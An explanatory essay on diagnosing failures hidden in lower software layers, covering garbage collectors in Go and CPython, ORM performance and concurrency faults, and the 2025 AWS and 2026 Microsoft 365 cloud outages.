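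The engineers suspected the garbage collector, but they had written the program carefully and it produced very little garbage. They read the source code of Go's runtime and found that it forces a collection if two minutes have passed without one, which explained the timing. They then tried to make the spikes smaller by running the collector more often, using a Go setting that starts a collection once memory has grown by a chosen percentage. No value made a difference, because the program allocated memory too slowly to reach the threshold within two minutes.

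The engineers still had to explain the size of the spikes. Each server kept a cache of tens of millions of records in memory, and the collector had to scan all of it to find the little that was garbage. Go's collector already ran concurrently with the program, but according to course notes from Virginia Tech it was not generational, so it could not skip the old records. If this explanation was right, a smaller cache would produce smaller spikes. The engineers added a setting to shrink the cache, and the spikes got smaller.

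The diagnosis was correct, but it did not lead to a good fix. With a smaller cache, the program had to fetch more records from the database, which made the slowest requests slower. The engineers settled on a compromise and kept it for a long time. In May 2019 they finished rewriting the program in Rust, which has no garbage collector because its compiler works out when to free each object. The spikes disappeared, and Discord could raise the cache's capacity to 8 million records.

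The engineers had tried Go versions 1.8 to 1.10, so their results may not hold for later versions. They don't describe any special training in memory management. Like Cloudflare's engineers, they could read Go's public source code. They could also test their explanation because they controlled the cache's size.

### A bad pointer in the Go heap

In *Debugging an evil Go runtime bug*, Hector Martin (2017) had to search much further for the cause of a crash. Martin, who had once worked at Google keeping its services running, installed a small monitoring program on a laptop. The program crashed within an hour, and after each restart it crashed in a different place, once while formatting text. In one crash, the garbage collector stopped with the message "found bad pointer in Go heap". The heap is the memory from which a program allocates its objects. As in Cloudflare's crash during stack scanning,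 the collector had run into a fault that lay outside it.

The program's developers guessed that the laptop was faulty, and a memory test found one bad bit out of about 275 billion. Martin warmed the memory with a heat gun, found three more bad bits and told the operating system to avoid all four. But the program kept crashing, and it was so small that it would hardly ever have used those bits.

When Martin restricted Go to a single thread, the crashes stopped, which suggested that threads were interfering with one another. He searched for the error messages and found an earlier report to the Go project, which the developers had closed without a diagnosis when they could no longer reproduce the failure in a newer version. The report included a short test program that crashed Martin's laptop within seconds, so he no longer had to wait hours for each crash.

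The test program didn't crash on any of Martin's other machines. But when Martin ran the laptop's kernel in a virtual machine on a home server, the program crashed there too, which ruled out the laptop's hardware. Martin then built the same kernel on a third computer, which had an older version of GCC, and the crashes stopped. After 29 more builds with different configurations, Martin had narrowed the difference to one setting, which affects when GCC copies a small function into the code that calls it.

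The setting applied to the whole kernel, which by then consisted of about 685 compiled files. To find the file responsible for the crashes, Martin computed 32 effectively random bits from each file's name and built 32 kernels. The first kernel used the safe setting for files whose first bit was 1 and the unsafe setting for the rest, the second kernel used the second bit, and so on. Whenever a kernel crashed, the responsible file had to be one with the unsafe setting, so Martin could discard about half of the remaining candidates. Ten halvings reduce 685 files to about one, and after the tenth crash one file remained. Martin drew no conclusions from kernels that kept running, since they might have crashed later.

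The file was part of the vDSO, a small library that the kernel places in every program's memory so that it can read the clock quickly. Go's developers had allowed the clock function 104 bytes of stack, with the comment "Hope that's enough!" Martin used Gentoo Hardened, a security-focused version of Linux whose default settings made the GCC compiler add a check against attacks on the stack. This check made the function touch an address about 4,000 bytes beyond the part of the stack in use.

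The check reads a value and writes the same value back, which ought to change nothing, but here the address could belong to another thread. If that thread stored something there between the read and the write, the check overwrote it. This explains why the crashes varied so much and why they stopped when Go used one thread.

Martin blamed Go, because the vDSO's specification doesn't limit how much stack the vDSO may use. Go's developers changed the runtime to switch to a larger stack before calling the vDSO, and the monitoring program stopped crashing. The investigation took about four weeks. It required someone who would suspect the memory chips, the kernel, the compiler and Go in turn, and who could read machine code at the end. Someone who knew only Go's garbage collector would probably have found nothing wrong with the collector.

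### CPython's incremental collector

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, counts the references to each object and frees the object as soon as the count reaches zero. This fails when objects refer to each other in a cycle, because each keeps the other's count above zero. A separate collector looks for cycles that the program can no longer reach. Up to version 3.13, it grouped objects into three generations by age and occasionally had to examine all of them at once, which could stop a program for seconds. Mark Shannon, a CPython developer, wrote an incremental collector that examines a fraction of the old objects at a time. In programs with a lot of data, it made the longest pauses at least ten times shorter.

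Python's developers had meant to release the new collector in 3.13 but withdrew it shortly before the release, after finding that it made the documentation tool Sphinx much slower. Wouters (2024), in *Python 3.13.0rc3 and 3.12.7 released*, explained that they would rather go back to the old collector than adjust the new one and risk making something else worse. In *Incremental GC and pushing back the 3.13.0 release*, an engineer at Meta described taking settings for the old collector that had worked very well for several of the company's programs and applying them to all of its Python programs. At least a dozen services began to run out of memory and crash.

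The incremental collector came out with Python 3.14 in October 2025. *Django: fixing a memory "leak" from Python 3.14's incremental garbage collection* (Johnson, 2026) describes a problem Johnson had with the collector in February 2026 while upgrading a client's Django site. On a rented server with 512 MB of memory, the command that updates the database's structure used more and more memory until the hosting company's software killed it at about 1 GB.

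A memory profiler on Johnson's computer showed no such growth. Johnson then ran the profiler on the server and kept copying its output file until the server died. The last, incomplete copy showed that more than half of the memory had gone to temporary classes that Django creates to work out what SQL to send. Each class refers to its fields and each field refers back to its class, so only the cycle collector can free them. Johnson compared the references that kept these classes in memory under Python 3.13 and 3.14 and found no new ones, which made the new collector the likely cause. Forcing a full collection after each update kept memory use flat.

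Johnson left the write-up unfinished until April. That month, Hugo van Kemenade, the release manager, announced in *Reverting the incremental GC in Python 3.14 and 3.15* (2026) that Python would return to the old collector, citing reports of "significant memory pressure in production environments".

Tim Peters, who had done much of the work on the old collector, wrote a small program to see how bad the problem could get. The program created one cycle at each step and abandoned an older one, so it never had more than 1,000 in use. With 1 MB of data attached to each cycle, it needed about 1 GB, but its memory use reached 15.6 GB. In *Improving incremental gc*, Peters reported that the old collector freed 1,000 dead cycles at about step 2,000 and continued at that pace. The new collector freed nothing until about step 20,000, and eventually it always had more than 90,000 dead cycles waiting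 to be freed.

Peters chose not to read the new collector's code, to approach the problem as a puzzled user would, but made little progress. Peters had understood the old collector "inside out" but had no usable mental model of the new one's settings. Making one of them 20 times smaller only lowered peak memory use from 15.6 to 13.5 GB.

Shannon explained in the same discussion that too many cycles were still in use when the collector first checked them. The new design then grouped these cycles with the old objects, which the collector could take a long time to check again. The previous design had a middle age group, where the collector caught most of them sooner. Neil Schemenauer, another CPython developer, had noticed the pile-up months earlier and worked on a patch in December 2025, but had not found time to finish it.

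On 10 May 2026, Python 3.14.5 restored the old collector, which brought back the long pauses. This was an unusual change for a minor update. Peters doubted that the technical problem was especially hard. He thought the developers had failed to agree on a goal, since Schemenauer had long worried about memory use while Shannon concentrated on pauses. The incremental collector had never gone through Python's formal process for reviewing major changes, and van Kemenade said it would have to before it could return in version 3.16.

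## Object-relational mappers and the database faults they hid

Whereas a garbage collector hides work inside a program, an ORM hides a separate program, the database, which often runs on another machine and serves many requests at once. Each trip to that machine takes time, so code that looks fast can be slow. Requests also overlap, so code that works correctly when run alone can store wrong data.

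To use an ORM, a programmer writes a class for each table and declares how the classes are related, for example that each order belongs to a customer. Each object then stands for one row. When a program asks for all the orders, the ORM sends the database `SELECT * FROM orders` and builds an object from each row returned. An order's row identifies its customer only by number, say 17. Under lazy loading, the ORM sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 17` only when the code reads `order.customer`. Under eager loading, it fetches the customers along with the orders, often using a join, which is a query that matches rows from two tables.

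### 201 queries for one page

Lazy loading saves work if a page shows no customers, but it does badly in a loop. Suppose a Django page lists 200 orders with their customers' names:

```python
for order in Order.objects.all():
    print(order.number, order.customer.name)
```

The first line sends one query and the second sends one for each order, so the page needs 201. Programmers call this the N+1 query problem. At 2 milliseconds per query, the page waits 402 milliseconds for the database. A single join would return the same information, and even if it took five times as long as one small query, the page would wait only 10 milliseconds. In Django, replacing `all()` with `select_related("customer")` fixes the problem.

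A programmer who tried the page with 5 test orders would wait 6 × 2 = 12 milliseconds and notice nothing. Automated tests would probably pass too, since the page shows the right names however many queries it sends.

*How not to structure your database-backed web applications* (Yang, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Lobsters, a discussion forum written in Ruby on Rails, a web framework with its own ORM. One page fetched 50 records, then ran a separate query for the story each record referred to. Eager loading combined the 51 queries and cut the page's loading time from 1.10 to 0.34 seconds.

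Loading everything eagerly can cause its own performance problems. In one shop that ran Spree, a Rails e-commerce application, a search page listed 405 products. Eager loading also brought in 13,811 variants of those products and 276,220 pieces of information about the variants, and the page froze. Spree's developers fixed it by fetching the information about the variants later.

ORM method names can also be misleading. In Rails, `any?` and `exists?` both check whether a table has a matching row, but in the versions that Yang and colleagues studied, `any?` counted all the matches while `exists?` stopped at the first. Developers need to understand the database to choose correctly between such calls, although the ORM was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

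### Slow pages in working applications

*Detecting Performance Anti-patterns for Applications Developed using Object-Relational Mapping* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2014) presents a tool that finds such loops without running the program. The tool marks every function that may reach the database, traces which functions call which, and flags any loop that leads to a marked function. It also flags data that a program loads eagerly and never uses.

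The researchers tried the tool on three Java systems: a sample application called Pet Clinic, the e-commerce system Broadleaf, and a large commercial system that they could not describe in detail. It flagged more than 700 places in Broadleaf. To find out which ones mattered, the researchers enlarged the test databases and ran the systems' own test suites more than 30 times before and after each repair. In Pet Clinic, the running time of one test fell from 130 seconds to 2, because the application had been fetching every visit each pet had made to the vet just to display the pets' names. In Broadleaf, removing the unused data shortened three of nine test suites by 12 to 16% and made no reliable difference to the other six, so many of the flagged places were probably not worth fixing.

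The team was made up of university researchers and two people from BlackBerry, so most of them were outsiders to the code. Developers had already discussed online one of the places the tool flagged in Pet Clinic. The commercial system's developers welcomed the tool and began adding it to their routine checks. Broadleaf's developers had not replied when the paper came out.

Yang and colleagues studied the two most popular Rails applications in each of six categories, such as forums and online shops. They filled each application's main table with 20,000 records, fewer than most of the live sites held, and had a program follow links at random for two hours. Eleven of the 12 applications had pages that took more than two seconds to load. The researchers traced the delays on the worst pages to 64 problems and fixed them by hand, which cut the average loading time of 39 pages from 4.17 to 0.69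 seconds. More than 78% of the fixes took fewer than five lines of code.

They also read 140 reports of slowness that the applications' developers had already dealt with. The most common cause, in 30 of the reports, was a missing index, the sorted list that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Only 3 of the 64 new problems were missing indexes. N+1 queries accounted for only 9 of the old reports but affected 15 of the 40 worst current pages. The developers could evidently diagnose some database problems once users complained, but they may have found missing indexes easier to spot than loops that looked like ordinary Ruby.

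The researchers reported all 64 problems. By publication, developers had responded to 14 of the reports, agreed with all 14 and fixed 7 of the problems. A simple checker then found 428 more places where the code used a slow ORM call instead of a fast one. Developers confirmed 53 of these and rejected none.

### Two requests at the same time

A slow page at least gives users something to complain about. Wrong data can sit in a database for years. In Rails, a programmer can require every user to have a different email address by writing `validates :email, uniqueness: true`. Before saving a new user, Rails searches the table for the address and inserts the row only if it finds no match. If two people, or one person clicking twice, submit the same address at almost the same moment, this can happen:

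| Step | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for ana@example.com, finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Searches for ana@example.com, finds nothing |
| 3 | Inserts the row | |
| 4 | | Inserts the row |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

The table now has two accounts with the same address, although both requests ran the check. Rails puts the search and the insertion into a transaction, a group of operations that the database completes together or not at all. Only the strictest isolation level, serializable, guarantees that transactions behave as if they ran one after another. PostgreSQL uses a weaker level by default, at which request B cannot read A's row until A commits, and by then B has already searched.

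A unique index in the database solves the problem. After `CREATE UNIQUE INDEX ON users (email)`, PostgreSQL checks for duplicates as part of each insertion. At step 4, B's insertion waits for A to finish. Once A commits, B's insertion fails with an error, and the application can then show a message that the address is already taken.

Some Rails programmers knew this. Prior explained the race in *The Perils of Uniqueness Validations* (2013) and pointed out that the check works in development, where requests seldom overlap. The Rails documentation warned about it too. But the framework's culture discouraged the remedy of putting the rule in the database. Rails's creator, David Heinemeier Hansson, disliked putting rules there and wrote, "I want a single layer of cleverness: My domain model" (quoted in *Feral Concurrency Control*, 2022).

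In *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, database researchers at Berkeley and Sydney, studied 67 open-source Rails projects with 1,957 tables. They counted 259 transactions and 9,986 "feral" rules, their term for integrity rules that applications enforce without the database's help.

The researchers considered a rule safe if two requests that each obeyed it could not break it when their results were combined. The rule "User numbers must be positive" is safe because combining two sets of positive numbers can't produce a negative one, but "User numbers must be unique" is not, because both requests may choose 1. *Feral Concurrency Control* reports that 86.9% of the uses of Rails's built-in checks were safe by this test when requests only added records, and 36.6% when requests also deleted them. For example, one request might delete a department while another adds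 an employee to it.

The researchers then sent overlapping requests to a test application. The uniqueness check reduced duplicates at least tenfold but still let about 700 through. The researchers had designed this workload to provoke the fault, and they acknowledged that real applications might have too little traffic for it to matter. Still, they found no application that had changed the default isolation level. Changing it would not have fully solved the problem, because PostgreSQL's serializable level had a confirmed bug in March 2015 that let duplicates through.

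The paper was news to some working programmers. In *Weird Tricks to Write Faster, More Correct Database Queries*, an engineer at the shipping company Shyp expressed surprise at how widespread the problem was and admitted writing many bad queries. *KCDC 2016* (2016), a talk on corrupt Rails data, said that almost every Rails database contains records that break the application's own rules and later cause "can't happen" bugs. These bugs are hard to diagnose because they may appear months or years after the requests that caused them.

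### Free laptops

An attacker can deliberately make requests overlap. In March 2014, someone sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved the same coins repeatedly before the balances updated. Flexcoin closed after losing all the Bitcoins it stored.

Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, looked for similar weaknesses in 12 online-shop applications, which together ran about 2 million websites. They used each shop normally, recorded the SQL it sent, and wrote a program to find operations that could go wrong if requests overlapped. The program flagged a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per application, or 37 when they limited it to columns that mattered, such as stock levels and gift-card balances. They then attacked their own copies of the shops, mostly by clicking quickly.

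Warszawski and Bailis confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, and Spree was the only application they tested that had none. Nine let an attacker corrupt the stock count, and eight let one spend a gift card more than once. The other five let a customer add an item to the basket during checkout and receive it without paying for it. In 17 of the 22 cases, the programmers had not grouped the relevant operations into a suitable transaction, so even the strictest isolation level would not have helped. ORMs deserve only part of the blame, since someone writing SQL by hand can make the same mistake. But ORMs appeared to have created many of the logged transactions automatically, and the researchers could not always tell whether a programmer had intended one.

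The researchers reported 18 of the vulnerabilities, and developers had confirmed seven by publication. Oscar's developers proposed locking the stock record while a request used it. Broadleaf's developers preferred to let customers use a voucher in overlapping orders, because a failed checkout would annoy customers. OpenCart's developer told the researchers to "use your brain!", closed both reports and blocked them from replying.

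Users had already reported corrupted data caused by four of the faults, and a user of the shop software Magento described a sale that left one product with a stock of −14. Explaining a negative stock count, unlike noticing it, requires knowledge of databases. Even Warszawski and Bailis were surprised when MySQL lost updates at an isolation level they expected to prevent such losses.

People outside web development had long had the knowledge needed to explain such faults. In *Concurrency Attacks in Web Applications*, Stender and Vidergar (2008) remarked that database administrators and operating-system designers had been solving these problems for decades. Stender and Vidergar thought web developers were caught between pressure to be productive and the abstractions they used.

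### Tools that show the SQL again

A query log lists the SQL that an application sends, so it makes an N+1 problem obvious. The orders page would produce 200 nearly identical lines. Chen and colleagues got their logs from log4jdbc, a small program that sits between a Java application and its database and records each query it passes on. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN would be little use here, because each of the 201 queries has a good plan. EXPLAIN helps with a missing index, where the log contains one harmless-looking query but the plan shows the database reading the whole table to answer it.

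N+1 detectors such as Bullet, a library for Rails, warn the developer about repeated queries, so someone who has never studied databases can notice the problem and often repair it. Yang and colleagues found much less help for the opposite mistake of loading too much.

Races are harder to see. The log of a single sign-up shows a search followed by an insertion, which is what the programmer intended, and only someone who knows about isolation levels would suspect a fault. Researchers are still working on tools to find races, including Chen, Kwon and Lee in *RACEDB*. *Augur* (2026) predicts faults from a record of past transactions. In one test on a standard benchmark, its stricter mode predicted a fault in 7 out of 10 runs, but it took about 35 minutes on average to analyse roughly 19 transactions, which is probably too slow for a developer to use after every change.

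### In defence of ORMs

Most queries in a typical application are simple, such as fetching one user by number or saving one order. An ORM writes these correctly and saves a lot of repetitive code. The studies give little reason to abandon ORMs. Calling the same ORM differently could solve about half of the performance problems that Yang and colleagues examined. Feral checks also catch the ordinary case of someone choosing a name already in use. A program can keep the check for its friendly error message and add a database constraint for safety.

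Programmers can also write their own queries where speed matters. Chen and colleagues did this in the Java ORM's query language for a test program that handled 100,000 department names one at a time, and the running time fell from 24.7 to 5.4 seconds.

It is hard to know where this matters. One commenter on a summary of *Feral Concurrency Control* guessed that ORMs speed up the 75% of database work that was already easy and make the other 25% much harder. The percentages are only an impression, but the studies suggest that the hard cases look just like the easy ones in the code.

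### AI-written database code

Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested whether language models protect a database's rules. They chose six rules that the database did not enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor, and for each one described an update or insertion that might break it. They had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each write the SQL for each request five times, for a total of 60 trials. They then ran another 60 trials with all six rules listed in the prompt.

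Without the list, none of the 60 answers checked anything. A human programmer could not have guessed the limit of five from the table definitions either, but the researchers thought the models should still have checked obvious rules, such as that no two people share an ID number.

The trials with the rules listed are more informative. In 40 of them, the model added a condition that made the statement do nothing if it would break a rule. The database reports no error then, so a program could easily carry on as if the update had succeeded. Another 15 answers ran a check and raised an error if it failed. Unless they also took suitable locks, these had the same weakness as Rails's uniqueness check, since two requests could both pass the check before either had saved anything. Some took locks, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Four answers had no check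 at all and one was empty. Only one of the 60 used the general solution, which is to use the serializable isolation level and retry after a conflict.

Kalumin and Deshpande judged the SQL by reading it and did not give the same tasks to human programmers, so the study can't show whether the models do worse than people. It also tested SQL that the models wrote directly, without an ORM. The researchers propose that databases enforce more kinds of rules themselves, and they have built software to do this. Their argument resembles the one Bailis and colleagues made about Rails, but it is more urgent because a program that a model writes for one task and then discards leaves no application code to hold the rules.

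It is unclear how often AI-written ORM code produces N+1 queries. A coding agent that tested the orders page on five rows would get a response in 12 milliseconds, just as a person would, and would have no more reason to check the query log.

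## Cloud platforms and failures that customers cannot inspect

The people who explained the failures in compilers, garbage collectors and ORMs had access to the layer that caused them. Cloudflare's engineers read Go's source code, Martin rebuilt a kernel dozens of times, and a Rails programmer can switch on a query log. A company that rents its database from a cloud platform doesn't have this access, because the provider owns the machines and the software that runs them, and keeps the logs and core dumps. The customer sees error messages, response times and a status page.

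Knowing how the lower layer works is therefore no longer enough to diagnose its failures. An engineer who helped build Amazon's database service and then took a job with one of its customers would know the design well, but could not look inside the service when it failed. Providers have good reasons to restrict access, since other customers' data passes through the same machines. Most customers probably also get better service than they could manage for themselves, but they depend on the provider's staff to notice when something breaks.

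### Gray failure

Cloud platforms are designed to keep working when parts break. They keep spare copies of almost everything, and failure detectors regularly send each server a test request and replace any that doesn't answer. muratbuffalo's *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) notes that spare copies help only if something detects that the original has failed. In 2017 Peng Huang and six colleagues at Microsoft gave the name gray failure to partial faults that go undetected, such as a network that drops some messages at random or a server that is slowly running out of memory.

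Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, call the key feature of gray failure "differential observability", which means that users can suffer from a problem the platform's own detectors don't detect. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives a simple example in which probes inside a data centre show a service working perfectly, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall.

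A hypothetical example shows how much a provider's monitoring can miss. Suppose a service fails 2% of requests at random, and a detector probes it every 10 seconds and raises an alarm after three failures in a row. The chance that any three consecutive probes all fail is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000, so the detector would take about two weeks on average to raise the alarm. Until then, the provider's monitors would show a healthy service, even though a customer's web page that needs 30 requests to succeed would fail about 45% of the time, because small chances of failure add up, as in the search that queries 100 machines.

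Redundancy can even reduce availability, a point that StorageMojo's *how high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) draws from the Microsoft paper. Networks route traffic around a dead switch but keep using one that drops only some of its traffic. If each switch has a 1% chance of being in that state and a large request passes through all of them, the request has about a 4% chance of encountering a faulty switch with 4 switches and a 28% chance with 32.

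A customer in this position can offer only statistics, which conflict with the provider's. Customers have occasionally identified a faulty cloud machine from the outside, but they needed the provider to confirm the fault and remove the machine.

### AWS, October 2025

Around midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, people began losing access to ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). All relied on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which was having problems in its northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services use.

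Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind the name change constantly as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, far too many for people to update by hand. A program called the Planner produces plans listing which machines should receive traffic for each name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

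The plan numbers here are made up. One Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it to one name after another, but runs into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner reaches plan 150, and a second Enactor quickly applies that plan to every name. The second Enactor then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. Just then, the first Enactor gets to DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, which removes every address under that name.

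The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan. Rails's uniqueness check fails for the same reason. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor for safety.

At 11:48 PM, programs that looked up DynamoDB's name began to get an empty record. The automation couldn't repair it because deleting the plan in use had left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another one. AWS's engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes into the outage. By 1:15, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes.

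The outage lasted until 2:20 PM, and most of it came from other systems that depended on DynamoDB. One was EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a lease on every physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but EC2 will not start a new one on a machine whose lease has expired. By 2:25 AM, many leases had expired.

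When DynamoDB came back, the software began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the software made no progress. AWS writes that the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several things carefully, because a wrong step could have made the problem worse. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines that ran the management software, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 5:28.

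That left a backlog of network settings. New virtual servers started up before their settings had arrived, and the load balancers, which spread traffic over servers, put some of them into use too early. Health checks then failed on working equipment, so automated software removed it from service, put it back when the next check passed, and sometimes removed it again. Unlike in a gray failure, where monitors miss a real fault, these monitors reported faults that did not exist. At 9:36 engineers turned off part of this automation, which brought the healthy machines back.

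AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also began building a test of the lease-recovery process, so that engineers who changed that software would know before an outage whether recovery still worked.

### Did staff departures slow the diagnosis?

On the day of the outage, Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies with their AWS bills, argued in The Register that AWS had lost the people who would have known where to look. He noted that about 75 minutes passed between AWS's first public notice of trouble and the notice that named DynamoDB. He also cited Amazon's layoffs of more than 27,000 people since 2022, and leaked figures suggesting that the company had wanted to keep many of those who left by choice.

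The argument is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The 75 minutes measure how quickly AWS told the public, and companies often announce a cause some time after their engineers have found it. According to AWS's own timeline, its engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source after 50 minutes. The staffing figures cover all of Amazon, and don't show who left the DynamoDB team or who was on call that night. It is also hard to say how fast a more experienced team would have been, because some of the engineers' tools were broken and many services that weren't the cause had failed at the same time. AWS's summary doesn't mention staffing, though the company would have little reason to bring it up.

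Experience may have mattered more after 2:25 AM, when engineers spent almost two hours finding a way to restart lease renewals. Someone who remembered a similar collapse might have limited the incoming work immediately. But the lack of a procedure could equally mean that nobody at AWS had seen this happen before, in which case the veterans wouldn't have known what to do either.

Harshit Omar, the chief technology officer of FluidCloud, gave a rival explanation. He told SiliconANGLE that "vibe coding", or letting AI write software from loose instructions, was making infrastructure more fragile. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that AI tools were involved in this incident, although they have been involved in others at Amazon.

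### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to their email and much of the rest of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, 20 November 2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that affected the gateway servers carrying traffic for Exchange Online, the company's email service.

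Microsoft introduced the defect in July, in an update meant to fix an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report at length, says that Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect could cause lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data, while the others wait. If tasks arrive faster than they can take their turns, the queue grows, and in this case it grew until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

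Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but on older machines with fewer processor cores. Testing on the weakest hardware normally makes sense because it tends to fail first. This defect, however, did more harm on newer machines, where more cores can compete for the same lock at once. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) adds that the simulated traffic in the company's labs did not match real conditions.

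Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the main outage, a problem with the chat service Teams caused its traffic to switch automatically to the gateways that also served Exchange. Nearly 14% of those gateways' capacity was out of service, and the North American working day brought traffic to its peak. The final report says the service could normally have coped with all three together. Isolated servers had been failing in some regions since the Teams traffic switched, but The Straits Times reports that for those 15 hours Microsoft had little idea that anything larger was wrong.

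When a gateway hung, the traffic system sent its users to healthy gateways, as designed, but this spread the failure. To see why, suppose 100 gateways each run at 75% of capacity, so together they carry the load of 75 gateways at full capacity.

| Gateways out of service | Gateways left | Load on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% |
| 14 | 86 | 87% |
| 24 | 76 | 99% |
| 25 | 75 | 100% |
| 80 | 20 | 375% |

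With 14 gateways out, the rest can still carry the load comfortably. After 10 more hang, the rest have almost no spare capacity, and after one more they have none. The collapse would begin sooner than this, because the defect made a gateway more likely to hang as its load rose, so each failure raised the chance of the next. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateways had stopped responding. The company divides its servers into separate groups to keep a failure in one from reaching the others, but Information Age reports that a separate fault let the failures spread between groups.

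The last row of the table also shows why restarting servers didn't work. If engineers bring back 10 of the 80 failed gateways, the 30 then running still receive two and a half times the traffic they can handle and hang again. The engineers would have to hold back traffic, restart many gateways at once, or remove the defect.

An alert reached the engineers at about 16:20 UTC. Overloaded servers suggest a surge in traffic, and the engineers took three hours to establish that total traffic had not risen and that the remaining servers were handling the missing servers' share. They restarted servers, tried to bypass the components they suspected, and changed the settings of some machines, but none of this had worked by 22:00. Lock contention is harder to spot than an empty DNS record because the affected server just looks overloaded.

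Engineers facing an outage usually look for recent changes and undo them. Here the recent changes, the shift of Teams traffic and the lost capacity, had triggered the failure but were not its underlying cause. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old. Microsoft also had "feature flags", switches that turn new code off without a new release, but Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, said that these too "were unable to quickly revert the change" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour, and they began releasing it about 15 hours after recognising the problem. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause.

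Microsoft's engineers needed their access to the source code, the servers and the record of every update to diagnose this failure, and even with it they took most of a day.

### What customers could do

Customers noticed both outages immediately, and in the AWS case they could also locate the fault. DNS is public, so anyone who looked up DynamoDB's name early in the morning of 20 October would have found no addresses. But they could not have found out why the record was empty, because the Enactors' code and logs were inside AWS. They also could not have restored the addresses.

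Microsoft's customers had even less information. They could rule out their own networks and ask other companies whether they had the same problem. Many of them employ Windows experts and run Windows on their own servers, but according to Microsoft, the defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not in the standard version of Windows. Even a customer who guessed the cause correctly could not have reproduced the failure to prove it.

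The other option is to move. AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could switch to those, although the copies lagged behind the originals in Virginia. InfoQ (2025) describes a debate after the outage about whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud altogether. Using several regions costs money all the time and does not always help. For about an hour and a half, customers in all regions were unable to query Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, with one common type of login, because a defect made it rely on a system in Virginia. Customers could hardly have planned for a dependency they could not see. If enough of them moved at once, they might also overload the place they moved to, much as Microsoft's rerouted traffic did.

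For almost three hours, AWS customers could not open or read support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to skip a check on customers' accounts if the system behind the check did not respond. Instead, that system returned incorrect responses, which caused the site to lock out legitimate customers.

After an outage, customers depend on what the provider chooses to tell them. AWS has committed to publishing a summary of any outage with broad and significant effects and to keeping it available for at least five years. Microsoft put its preliminary report in a part of its site that only customers' administrators can open, and many other people read about it in the press. In that report, Microsoft said an unrelated issue had taken the 14% of capacity out of service, but in the final report, five days later, it attributed the reduced capacity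 to planned maintenance. The final report is presumably right, but nobody outside Microsoft can check it.

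## Crashes traced to processors and system libraries

In 2026, engineers at OpenAI identified a faulty machine at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, by comparing the crashes of a program they ran there. An unrelated bug in a system library was also crashing the program, and for much of the investigation the engineers thought a single fault was causing all the crashes.

### Crashes with no plausible cause

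Bronson (2026), who was on the team, describes the investigation in *Core dump epidemiology*. The program was Rockset, a service that finds the data ChatGPT needs to answer a question, such as past conversations. Rockset is written in C++, so a mistake in its code can make it write to the wrong part of memory.

When a program calls a function, it saves on the stack the address it should return to. In these crashes, an ordinary function seemed to finish and then return to an address that contained no code. Sometimes the saved address was zero, and sometimes the stack pointer was off by 8 bytes, the size of one address.

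C++ programs rarely fail in either way. A stray write is very unlikely to hit a saved address and nothing around it. Compiled code normally adjusts the stack pointer directly only at the start and end of a function, and Rockset used none of the unusual features that change it elsewhere. The engineers and ChatGPT proposed many explanations, but there was strong evidence against every one.

The engineers first examined a few core dumps closely. Most of the crashes had happened inside one large function, `updateDocument`, which called so many other functions that they couldn't tell which had been running when the stack went wrong. They also searched the logs for similar crashes, but the crashes had garbled the stack traces, so every search missed some similar crashes and included unrelated ones. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes came from several regions and types of machine.

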